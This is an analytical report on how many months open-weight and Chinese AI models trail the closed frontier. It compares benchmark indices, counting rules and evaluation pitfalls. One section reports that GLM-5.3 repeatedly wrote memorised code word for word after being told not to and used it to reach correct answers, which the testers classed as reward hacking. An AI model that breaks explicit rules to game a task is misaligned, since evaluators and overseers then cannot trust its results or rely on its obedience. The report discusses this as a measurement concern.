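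The gap between GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3 grew from 9 points to 25 because the tests changed. From one version to the other, GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 points to 57, while GLM-5.3 fell from 44 to 32. Because this comparison uses the same two models on both versions, it rules out different models as the main cause of the change in the overall gap, though they might explain some of it.

Sridhar Ramaswamy, who runs the data company Snowflake, asked whether open models had really been catching up or whether the old tests had leaked. Nathan Lambert, who co-founded the research company Trillium Labs and supports open-weight models, told Business Insider he thought the old ranking had overrated open models, VnExpress reports.

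Scores on individual tests suggest that private tests were not the main reason for Kimi K3.1 Pro's 12-point deficit. It trailed Opus 5.5 by 31 points on HLE-Diamond and by 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science, both of which are public. After weighting, these two gaps account for about 7 of the 12 points. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, another public test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than any other model. Terminal-Bench-Science was new to the index, so developers may have had little time to train for it, and a new public test can work much like a private one. This explanation fits HLE-Diamond less well, because HLE-Diamond is a revised version of a test that developers had known for well over a year.

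Harder questions can also widen a score gap, even if they are no more secret than the easier ones. Artificial Analysis made its CritPt subset by removing 30 of 70 problems. Seven frontier models had solved all 30 in every attempt. On the remaining 40, Opus 5.5 scored 61% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45%. If both models would also have solved the 30 removed problems, the 16-point gap would be about 9 points on the full set.

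The marking could also introduce bias. The judges for AA-Briefcase are all closed American models, three for the checklist items and three for comparing two models' work. Artificial Analysis says that using several judges reduces favouritism toward any one developer. But it would not remove a preference that all the closed models share, and such a preference would make open-weight models look worse.

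The clearest contrast with a developer's own results is in coding. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a score of 74.2% for the model on the Deep-SWE coding benchmark, just above Claude Opus 5 at 74.0%. On the private FrontierCode 2.0, the October version of the same model scored 28%, against 46% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Both closed models are newer than Opus 5, so part of the 18-point gap with Opus 5.5 is due to progress at the frontier.

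The wider gap in points does not necessarily mean a longer lag in months. On the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis launched alongside version 5, Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind at release.

### Right answers that break the rules

Keeping the questions private does not help much if the material behind them is public. In Irregular's tests, for instance, GLM-5.3 often used code memorized in training to find flaws hidden in open-source software. Cutting off internet access cannot prevent this. FrontierCode 2.0 also uses real open-source software, so its private tasks could have the same weakness.

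In those tests, GLM-5.3 was allowed to use what it had memorized. Irregular then ran separate tests in which it explicitly prohibited the model from writing out code from memory. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly did so anyway, word for word, and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular classed this as reward hacking, which means getting the rewarded result while evading the point of the task. AsiaOne also reported in October 2026 that the model had repeatedly ignored instructions.

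An evaluator who checks only the final answer would count these runs as successes. That shortens GLM-5.3's measured lag if the closed models follow the rule more often. Estimating the effect in months would require knowing how often the closed models break the rule. Evaluators could remove the effect by reading the transcripts and scoring forbidden shortcuts as failures.

### Reasoning effort, budgets and agent software

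The lag looks longer if something lowers the follower's score, and shorter if something lowers the scores of older closed models, because the frontier then seems to have reached each level later.

Scores can depend heavily on reasoning effort, a setting on most leading models that controls how much they work through a problem before answering. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest setting and 35 at its lowest, which costs about a tenth as much per task. At the lowest setting it would rank well below Kimi K3.1 Pro. Comparing a follower at full effort with closed models at a default or low setting therefore makes the lag look shorter. This problem grew between versions 4.3 and 5 of the index, as the range between Claude Sonnet 5.5's lowest and highest settings went from 20 points to 29 and GPT-6.1 Sol's went from 10 to 20.

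A token budget limits how long a model can work. CAISI counts each output token as 1 and each new input token as 0.23, then adds 0.02 for every input token, new or repeated. Suppose an agent writes 300,000 tokens and reads 500,000 tokens of new material, and rereading its own history brings its total input to 20 million. It has used 300,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 815,000 weighted tokens, which is within CAISI's limit of one million for PortBench. A tight limit hurts models that need more tokens to solve the same problem. It lengthens the measured lag if those are mostly open-weight models, but shortens it if the leading models benefit most from long runs.

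Developers can run their own tests without time limits. Z.ai reports on its *GLM-5.3* page that it ran the CyberGym security test at maximum effort with no time limit on any task. Comparing such a score with a closed model's score from a time-limited test would make the lag look shorter.

Z.ai ran that test inside Claude Code, which Anthropic builds for its own models, so a developer may prefer a rival's agent software to a neutral agent. CAISI uses the same simple agent for every model. This compares the models fairly, but it can understate the lag between products if the closed developers' own software gets more out of their models. An agent that works poorly with an open-weight model can overstate the lag, and by much more. GLM-5.3's score on ExploitBench rose from 4% to 52% after the Japanese testers changed how their program handled the model's earlier reasoning.

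### Prompts, compressed weights and refusals

For the mathematics tests in its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. Mathematics was one of four equally weighted domains, so a standard prompt would have lowered GLM-5.2's overall average by roughly 1 to 2.5 points. In CAISI's May results, each point in the average corresponded to a little over 20 points of ability, and the frontier gained about 54 points of ability a month. By that rough conversion, the standard prompt would have added between half a month and a month to GLM-5.2's overall lag. The developer's prompt is the right choice for measuring what a model can do, but a buyer who will not use it can expect the longer lag.

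Compressing the weights can also lengthen the lag. Hosts often store each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory a model needs but can lower its scores. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to scaling01, would need 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 2.8 at 8 bits. CAISI ran the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own customers. CAISI checked for lost performance by reproducing Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and a 2026 mathematics contest. People who compress a model further to fit their own hardware may get a weaker model than the one in the published estimate.

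Refusals mostly affect closed models' scores. If a closed model's safeguards block a question, the evaluator may mark it as a failure, which lowers the measured frontier and makes the lag look shorter. CAISI avoided this by testing Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards off. Artificial Analysis warns that blocked questions may lower closed models' scores on its index, but says the effect is not material. The effect could be material on cyber or biology tests. Open-weight models can refuse too, and CAISI left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place. Someone who removed them might get better results on dangerous tasks, so the lag for misuse could be shorter than CAISI measured.

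### A checklist for judging an estimate

- Does the estimate give a lag in months or only a score gap, and what counting rule does it use?
- Which closed models does it include, and does it count from announcements, launches or the release of weights?
- Who chose the tests, and did they commit to them before seeing the scores?
- Could the follower's developer have trained on the questions, or on close imitations of them?
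- If private tests give a longer lag, do they match the public ones in subject and difficulty?
- Did one evaluator run all the models, with comparable effort, budgets and agent software?
- Did the evaluator reproduce the follower's published scores, including one from a long agent task?
- Did the closed models have their safeguards on or off, and does that suit the question?
- Did anyone read the transcripts for memorised answers and broken rules?

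## What the estimates show for open-weight models from 2023 to 2026

Open-weight models took 16 months to match GPT-4. Estimates of the overall lag in 2026 range from about two to ten months, and much of that spread comes from the choice of tests and counting rules. Epoch AI estimates an average lag of four months for early 2026 (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). The table lists this and the other main estimates in order of when the period each one describes ends.

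| Period or model | Source | Measured on | Counting rule | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to July 2024 | Epoch AI | ECI | wait for a match with GPT-4 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Raschka | Progress Index | first-above, at release | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index | first-above, at release | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Raschka | Progress Index | first-above, at release | 4.3 |
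| September 2024 to May 2025 | Cloutier and colleagues | reasoning tests | wait for a match with o1-preview | 8.5 |
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI | average | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | nine benchmarks, IRT | trend lines | 8 |
| January to May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | ECI | daily average, 5% allowance | 4 |
| Up to May 2026 | *How far behind are open models* | 17 benchmarks | score thresholds | 4–6 public, 8–10 private |
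| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | fifteen benchmarks, IRT | nearest closed model | 6 |
| Up to June 2026 | Dborin | 18 Artificial Analysis measures | average across measures | just under 5 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01 | preliminary ECI | first-above to last-beaten, at launch | 4.4–5.3 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Raschka | Progress Index | first-above, at release | 3.1 |
| Up to September 2026 | Mozilla | METR time horizons | fitted trends | 4.4 |
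| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Raschka | Progress Index | first-above, at release | 2.1 |
| Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | Raschka | Progress Index | first-above, at release | 5.7 |

### From GPT-4 to Kimi K2 Thinking

The closed models that open-weight developers were trying to match improved unusually little in 2023 and early 2024 because, according to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than more capable.

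Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025 looks too low. On Epoch AI's own scores, no open-weight model matched GPT-4 for 497 days, or 48% of that period. During those days the lag rose from at least zero to at least 497 days, with a mean of at least 8.2 months. Even if the lag had been zero for the rest of the period, the daily average would be 3.9 months. Epoch AI must therefore have accepted fairly loose matches or averaged over something other than days.

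Estimates of how far DeepSeek R1 trailed the closed frontier in January 2025 differ by about a factor of two. The Progress Index puts the lag at 4.3 months. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says DeepSeek was roughly eight months behind at the time, although it had matched some important abilities sooner. He adds that R1 came out just before a run of American releases, when the gap looked smallest.

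Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, a week after Epoch AI published its estimate of an average three-month lag. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model up to then but did not estimate its lag in months. The published scores can be used for a rough estimate. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 56% on SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4, and it also trailed Opus 4 on both cyber tests. Opus 4 had been out for 168 days, so the lag on these tasks was at least five and a half months. In mathematics, Kimi K2 Thinking beat the three-month-old GPT-5 on one contest and lost to it on another.

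Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.6 on the ECI, below o4-mini and o3, which OpenAI had released in April. By a strict count, it was at least 6.7 months behind the closed frontier, more than double the average lag that Epoch AI had just published.

### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would make the lag two months at most. On the Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind. CAISI judged it "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release and matched it to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Cloutier and colleagues matched it to the same model using different tests.

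Two independent evaluators reaching the same match is good evidence for six months. But it does not follow that open-weight models had gained two months on the frontier since April, when DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind by CAISI's count. CAISI's July assessment lists scores for both models on seven tests outside cyber:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PortBench | 41.7% | 43.8% |
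| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3% | 73.6% |
| FrontierScience | 74.5% | 73.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4% | 90.4% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 98.6% | 97.1% |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5% | 96.4% |
| SMT 2025 | 97.8% | 95.7% |

The differences are all about 2 points or less, and chance could easily produce them. If the two models were equally capable, GLM-5.2 would have the longer lag, because Z.ai released it 53 days later. But GLM-5.2 did better on the cyber puzzles, scoring 39% against an estimated 32%. The rest of the apparent gain probably comes from CAISI changing its scale between May and July, when it dropped abstract reasoning.

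### What Mozilla measured

Two figures from Mozilla's reports are widely repeated. In July 2026, Mozilla announced that the performance gap had narrowed to "just 3%", but this is a difference in scores and cannot be read as a lag in time. The September edition gives a lag of about 4.4 months. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* described that figure as in line with Epoch AI's estimate.

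Mozilla ran no capability tests to get that number. It fitted trends to METR's published time horizons, in what it calls a "simplified reproduction". In Mozilla's fit, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, and closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight ones:

5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

The calculation is new, but it uses data from METR, which has tested few recent open-weight models. The other capability figures come from Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI, Arena and the developers themselves. Mozilla's own data come from a survey of about 1,400 developers on how they use models. Tom's Hardware notes that Mozilla advocates open models and that its chief technology officer had described the report as partly advocacy.

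A 5% allowance reduces Epoch AI's estimate of the lag from six months to four. Mozilla's fit has no such allowance, so its agreement with Epoch AI is weaker support than it appears.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and within days published estimates of its lag ranged from weeks to half a year. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who wrote that the gap between China and the United States had narrowed from a conventional six to eight months to "something approaching a matter of weeks". In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Nathan Lambert suggested three to five months, down from a debated six to nine. thezvi estimated four months or more, with a median guess of six. Raschka later counted 95 days.

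Most of this disagreement comes from the scale. Every lag in the next table runs from the release of the first public closed model known to score at least as high as Kimi K3 to the launch of Kimi K3.

| Measured on | Closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 37 days |
| Progress Index | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | 84 days |
| Preliminary ECI | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 133 days |
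| FrontierMath | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | at least 217 days |

Fedasiuk's claim fits the top row. The evidence in Shen's article is that Kimi K3 ranked below only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis and beat both in Arena's test of front-end coding. On the Intelligence Index, scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, depending on whether the count starts from Fable 5 or from Opus 4.8. Moonshot's claim was more modest than Fedasiuk's, since its announcement said that Kimi K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

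Raschka used another index from the same firm. Kimi K3 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the Intelligence Index but not on the Progress Index, which alone moves the start of the count by 47 days. Raschka's 95-day count also includes the 11-day wait for the weights to be released.

thezvi drew on more varied evidence:

- A preliminary ECI score put Kimi K3 between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which he read as six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic.
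- Kimi K3 seemed clearly weaker than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced 100 days before the launch.
- The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the quality of its pretraining about eight months behind, based partly on how well it did mathematics without writing out its reasoning.
- Moonshot had run all its benchmarks at maximum effort, and thezvi expected the scores to overstate practical performance.
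- AISI had found lags of four to seven months in cyber for earlier open-weight models.

Some of this evidence does not support a six-month lag. Kimi K3's neighbours on the ECI, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, were 5.3 and three months old, which suggests a lag of less than six months, although the fitted trend lines on the ECI give 6.1 months in scaling01's calculation. Greenblatt's estimate describes one stage of training, and thezvi thought Moonshot was closer to the frontier in the later stages, partly because of distillation. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, found Kimi K3 about equal in agentic coding to the best public models of the first quarter, which were between three and a half and six and a half months old.

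Mythos Preview is harder to exclude. If restricted models count, the lag at launch was probably at least 100 days. "A matter of weeks" therefore describes the lag behind the models American companies were selling, as measured by one index's mix of tests. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems carry 58% of that index's weight.

The preliminary ECI has the opposite bias because it left out ordinary software engineering, one of Kimi K3's strengths. It used mathematics, science questions, factual recall, chess puzzles and two agent benchmarks. The score is also imprecise, at 155.5 with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. Based on the scores in Epoch AI's May table, those bounds correspond to lags of 7.1 and 2.8 months. This range is evidence against a lag of five weeks, but it is consistent with both Raschka's estimate of three months and thezvi's of six.

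By 1 September, the best open-weight model was five ECI points behind the leader, or a little over four months at the frontier's recent pace, according to Mozilla's chart of Epoch AI's scores. A lag of three to six months is a fair estimate for Kimi K3 in general use, and a buyer who mainly wants a coding agent could reasonably assume a shorter lag.

### Whether the lag is growing or shrinking

Several series of estimates appear to show open-weight models catching up. The lags yaroslavvb measured on the Intelligence Index fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 to 2.2 for V4 Pro and 3.4 for GLM-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues found that catch-up times halved from one era to the next. Mozilla's fit also implies that the lag is shrinking fast, because task lengths double every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 for closed ones. If those rates had held for a year, the lag would have been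 about nine months in September 2025.

These results depend heavily on their starting points. DeepSeek V3's 9.8 months is the most doubtful lag in the first series, since V3 was only 3.5 months behind on the ECI. The halving that Cloutier and colleagues describe holds only if R1 failed to match o1-preview. If R1 matched it after 4.3 months, as it did on the Progress Index, the lag in their series falls from over a year to 4.3 months by January 2025, then rises to 4.8 or 6 months.

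Other evidence suggests that the lag has grown. On the 17 benchmarks in *How far behind are open models*, the lag was smallest around R1's release and has increased since, though part of that increase may come from how the method dates long lags. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four, and Edwards and Emberson describe the newer gap as slightly larger.

The increase in the average score gap, from around 7 points in the earlier period to 8 in the later one, is too small to mean much. The 90% interval for the later figure runs from 7 to 11. Epoch AI also refitted the index between the two estimates, and averaged over 34 months for one and five months for the other.

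Dborin's average lag stayed flat at just under five months because the coding lag fell steeply while the lag on most other measures rose moderately. This helps to explain why the series disagree. An index that gives more weight to coding will show open-weight models catching up, and one that gives more weight to other subjects may show them falling further behind. The same split appears in scaling01's trend lines for Chinese and American models, which converge on the Intelligence Index but not on the ECI.

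A fairer test of the trend is to measure how long each leading closed model stayed ahead of open-weight models on a single scale, as the table does with Epoch AI's scores. In the last column, an open-weight model counts as a match if it scored within 2.5 points of the closed model, a gap smaller than the usual margin of error on a single score.

| Closed model | Passed by | Wait | Wait, allowing 2.5 points |
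|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B | 16.3 months | 13.8 months (DeepSeek-V2) |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek R1 | 4.3 months | 3.5 months (DeepSeek V3) |
| o3, April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 months | 3.3 months (Qwen3, July 2025) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 8.4 months | 5.7 months (Kimi K2.5) |

The fall in the lag after GPT-4 is far too large to be explained by error in the scores, and it appears in both columns. The rise since R1 is less certain. The wait roughly doubled on the strict count, but with the allowance it was no longer for o3 than for o1-preview. The data are consistent with a lag that has grown by a few months since January 2025 or has hardly changed.

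Raschka's lags at release show no clear direction either. The lag fell by 31 days from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, but that drop alone doesn't show progress. Had Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5, its lag would have been counted from a later closed model and could have been up to 47 days shorter. Ergo scored higher than Kimi K3 on this index, but its lag is long partly because Amazon released it 127 days after Kimi K3.

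The gap in ability can also widen while the lag in months stays steady. On the ECI, the leading model was 2 points ahead when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and 6 points ahead when Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. Closed models are also released more often. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic together released one every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agentic era. A four-month lag therefore grew from about one release to more than two in 2026. thezvi makes the same point about Kimi K3, writing that the gap was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now".

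## How far Chinese and second-tier developers trail the leader

Headlines about the AI race often merge three comparisons that can give very different answers: open-weight models against closed ones, China against the United States, and one company against the leader. By Epoch AI's scores, Kimi K3 was both the best open-weight model and the best Chinese model on 1 September 2026, and it was 5.9 months behind under the first-above convention. On the same day, Meta and xAI were each 6.8 months behind, and the French company Mistral was more than 20 months behind.

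A group's lag on any day is the smallest lag among its members, because only its best model counts. A country therefore always looks at least as close to the frontier as any one of its companies. Its lag is usually steadier too, since one company may go a year without a new flagship model while others keep releasing theirs.

### Why China and open weights nearly coincide

Every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, and the leading American models have stayed closed. Chinese models and open-weight models are therefore measured against the same leaders. Most leading Chinese models are also open-weight, so the two lags can differ only when the best Chinese model is closed or the best open-weight model is not Chinese.

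The first case arose on 19 May 2026, when Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max, which it offers only as a service. Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.6 on the ECI, ahead of the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, at 151.0. That put China 159 days behind the frontier and open-weight models 182 days behind. The 23-day difference disappeared in July, once Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.

The second case last arose on these scores in December 2024, when Microsoft's Phi-4 was the best open-weight model for two weeks. Llama 3.1 405B had held that position for 58 days earlier that year.

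### An average of seven months

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. For each day, it took the best Chinese model and found the last date when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4, 14 months after its release. At the end of the period, no Chinese model had passed o3, which was released in April 2025.

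Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of only three months from January 2023 to October 2025. The two comparisons are nearly the same, so the four-month difference between their results needs explaining.

One possible reason is that for those 58 days in 2024, an American open-weight model, Llama, matched GPT-4o, while the best Chinese model, Qwen2-72B, matched only GPT-4. The other is the counting rule. Epoch AI's description of its US-China method sounds like the first-above convention, but the published range fits the last-beaten convention better. DeepSeek R1 came out 4.3 months after o1-preview, which it matched, but only 34 days after o1, which scored higher, so a first-above count would have produced a minimum of about one month.

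The table applies both rules to both comparisons to separate the two effects. It uses Epoch AI's September 2026 scores and its one-point tolerance, and averages the lag over every day from 7 June 2024 to 30 October 2025. The period starts on the day a Chinese open-weight model first came within a point of GPT-4 on those scores.

| Counting rule | Open-weight against closed | China against the US |
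|---|---|---|
| Last-beaten | 6.3 months | 7.9 months |
| First-above | 3.2 months | 3.6 months |

Llama accounts for the whole difference between the columns, which is 1.6 months under one counting rule and 0.4 under the other. Changing the rule moves either column's average by three to four months. The published averages of three and seven months are close to opposite corners of the table, so most of the difference between them probably comes from the counting rule. The match doesn't prove this, because the published averages cover longer periods and use older editions of the scores.

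The counting rule may also explain why Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) put the American lead at less than three months, down from more than a year. That lead is below Epoch AI's minimum but close to the first-above averages. The tests also differed. The firm's index then consisted of seven tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and coding, with no separate test of agent work.

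Release dates may slightly understate the American lead. scaling01 suggests that American laboratories test their models for safety much more thoroughly before release, which could add about a month to the lead. CAISI, a US government agency, estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the American frontier by eight months.

### Why 2.7% is not a lag

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a much smaller-sounding American lead of 2.7%. This is a gap in public leaderboard scores, and converting it to months requires knowing how fast the leading scores were rising.

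The percentage gap also depends on where a scale's zero is set. On 1 March 2026, the best American model had 156.2 points on the ECI and the best Chinese model had 148.2, a gap of 5.1%. The ECI's zero point is arbitrary, and adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the percentage gap to 0.7% but leave the lag at 6.8 months.

Ratings based on people's votes have the same problem. Suppose the leader has 1,500 points and the best Chinese model is 2.7%, or about 40 points, behind. On an Elo scale, voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. The Chinese model would be about four months behind if the leading score rose by 10 points a month, and about two months behind if it rose by 20. A 2.7% gap could therefore mean Epoch AI's seven months or a far shorter lag.

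### How long a leader stays ahead

The lead over the nearest rival is usually much shorter than the lead over China or open-weight models. Epoch AI measured how long each model held the top ECI score:

| Model | Reached the top | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 61 |
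| o3-pro | June 2025 | 58 |

The models that have led since GPT-4 held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one smaller than the error in the scores, so some of these leads may have lasted longer.

When the data ended in June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 points to 161.0. In the September edition, Fable 5 is ahead by 162.5 to 161.7, so GPT-5.5 Pro's lead ended after 47 days. If GPT-5.5 Pro had stayed ahead of every other model, its lead would have reached 131 days by 1 September and replaced o1's as the second-longest.

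These figures don't show how long a company leads, because a model often loses first place to its own developer's next release. A company can stay ahead for half a year or more even though no single model does. In the September edition, OpenAI held the top score for 216 days in 2025, with o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in turn. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then led for 23 days, and then OpenAI led for another 180.

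### Second-tier developers on the ECI

Grok 4.6, which xAI released on 12 August 2026, shows how to calculate one company's lag. It scored 156.15, between two former leaders from OpenAI, GPT-5.2 Pro (155.07 on 11 December 2025) and GPT-5.3 Codex (156.22 on 5 February 2026):

- last-beaten lag: 11 December to 12 August = 244 days, or 8.0 months
- first-above lag: 5 February to 12 August = 188 days, or 6.2 months
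- interpolated lag: Grok's score is 94% of the way between the two, or 53 days into a wait of 56, so the lag is 191 days, or 6.3 months

The 90% interval for Grok 4.6's score runs from 154.5 to 158.3. If the leaders' scores are treated as exact, the first-above lag is 8.0 months at the lower bound and 5.3 months at the upper bound.

The next table repeats the calculation for each company's highest-scoring model in the September edition, with lags in months. It includes Kimi K3 for comparison, dated from the launch of its service.

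| Company | Model | Released in 2026 | ECI | First-above, at release | Last-beaten, at release | First-above, 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.33 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | 157.12 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 12 August | 156.15 | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | 155.16 | 5.9 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
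| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 15 July | 150.17 | 9.2 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 28 April | 142.51 | 16.3 | 19.5 | 20.5 |

By this measure, the best Chinese developer was slightly ahead of Meta and xAI and level with Google. The United States led China because of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the national lag does not mean that most of the American companies in the table were ahead.

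Google's position is weak evidence about the state of its research, since its best-scoring model at the time was from its cheaper Flash line. Mistral's current lag is the least certain, because the table has no Mistral model newer than April.

Meta's lag has varied widely. Llama 4 Maverick was 6.8 months behind the leader when Meta released it in April 2025. Meta then released no new model for a year, and its lag grew to 18.8 months by 7 April 2026. The next day it released Muse Spark, which was 4.6 months behind. Measurements taken in March and a few weeks later would have led to opposite conclusions about whether Meta was still competitive.

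### The same companies on another index

xAI and Meta are much closer to the frontier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Grok 4.6 at 61 points, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and just below Claude Fable 5 at 62. If Fable 5, released on 9 June, was the first model to reach 61, Grok 4.6 was 64 days (2.1 months) behind at release, a third of its first-above lag on the ECI.

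The difference for Meta is smaller. *Muse Spark 1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Meta's model tied with GPT-5.4 in July at 51 points, 9 below the leader. GPT-5.4 was 126 days old, so the lag was 4.1 months, compared with 6.9 on the ECI. By September, Artificial Analysis had scored Meta's newer Muse Spark 1.3 at 48 on a revised version of the index, between GPT-5.6 Sol at 47 and Fable 5 at 50. Meta was then about three months behind, counting from Fable 5's release.

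As with Kimi K3, the lags are probably shorter on the Intelligence Index because of the weight it gives to coding and agent work. A reasonable estimate is that in the summer of 2026, xAI and Meta trailed by two to four months on such work and by six to eight months in general capability.

Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in July that xAI, Moonshot, Meta and Z.ai had all come within single digits of the top score since early June, whereas one or two labs at a time had held the frontier for most of the time since late 2022. A single-digit gap can still mean a lag of four months, as it does for Muse Spark 1.1.

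### American and Chinese open-weight models

Meta was the main American developer of open-weight models until Llama 4. Muse Spark was Meta's first model without open weights, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). The best American open-weight models have since come from other companies, but they have trailed the Chinese ones.

The table gives first-above lags, in months, on the day each American model came out. The first two rows use the September edition of the ECI, and the third uses the Progress Index.

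| American open-weight model | Released | Its lag | Lag of the best Chinese open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 5 August 2025 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 4 June 2026 | 14.1 | 6.5 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1 December 2026 | 5.7 | 3.0 |

Ergo's lag is much shorter than Nemotron's, but the change of index makes it hard to tell how much American open-weight models improved between June and December.

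On 3 December, Raschka found Ergo 177 days, or about six months, behind the frontier and Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind. Ergo had 323 points, a level that Claude Fable 5 reached on 9 June. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, from 1 September. Raschka concludes that the American and Chinese open-weight leaders were about three months apart by this measure.

Those three months are the 84 days between the releases of the two Claude models, so they measure the lag by the closed frontier's progress. Comparing the open-weight models directly gives a shorter lag. Kimi K3 had scored below Ergo's level, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first Chinese model in Raschka's comparison to pass it, on 4 November. Amazon reached that level 27 days later, on 1 December.

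Both figures are correct. A buyer who has to avoid Chinese models can expect abilities the closed frontier had six months ago, rather than three. The 27-day figure is the right one for judging how quickly American open-weight developers follow Chinese ones.

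## Using a measured lag to forecast

The usual way to predict when a follower will reach a closed model's level is to add the latest measured lag to that model's release date:

forecast date = closed model's release date + lag

In May 2026 CAISI estimated that Chinese models lagged the frontier by about eight months. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so adding eight months gives a forecast of late December 2026 for a Chinese model as good as GPT-5.5. CAISI did not make this forecast itself.

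This calculation assumes that the follower keeps pace with the leader. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, and American models were gaining roughly 54 points a month. If Chinese models gained 48 points a month from V4's release, they would need 9.6 months to gain 460 points and would match GPT-5.5 in February 2027. The choice of measurement affects the forecast as much. Using CAISI's July result for GLM-5.2, a lag of six months, changes the forecast to late October.

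Results so far favour the earlier dates. On 17 July Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Kimi K3 comparable to GPT-5.5, which was then less than three months old. In Epoch AI's September scores, Kimi K3 is 1.3 points below GPT-5.5, well within the margin of error. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed GPT-5.5 on the Progress Index when its weights were released on 4 November, 195 days (6.4 months) after GPT-5.5 came out. None of these results uses CAISI's scale, though, and open-weight models could take longer to match GPT-5.5 on the private software and cyber tests where V4 did worst.

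### Which lag to add

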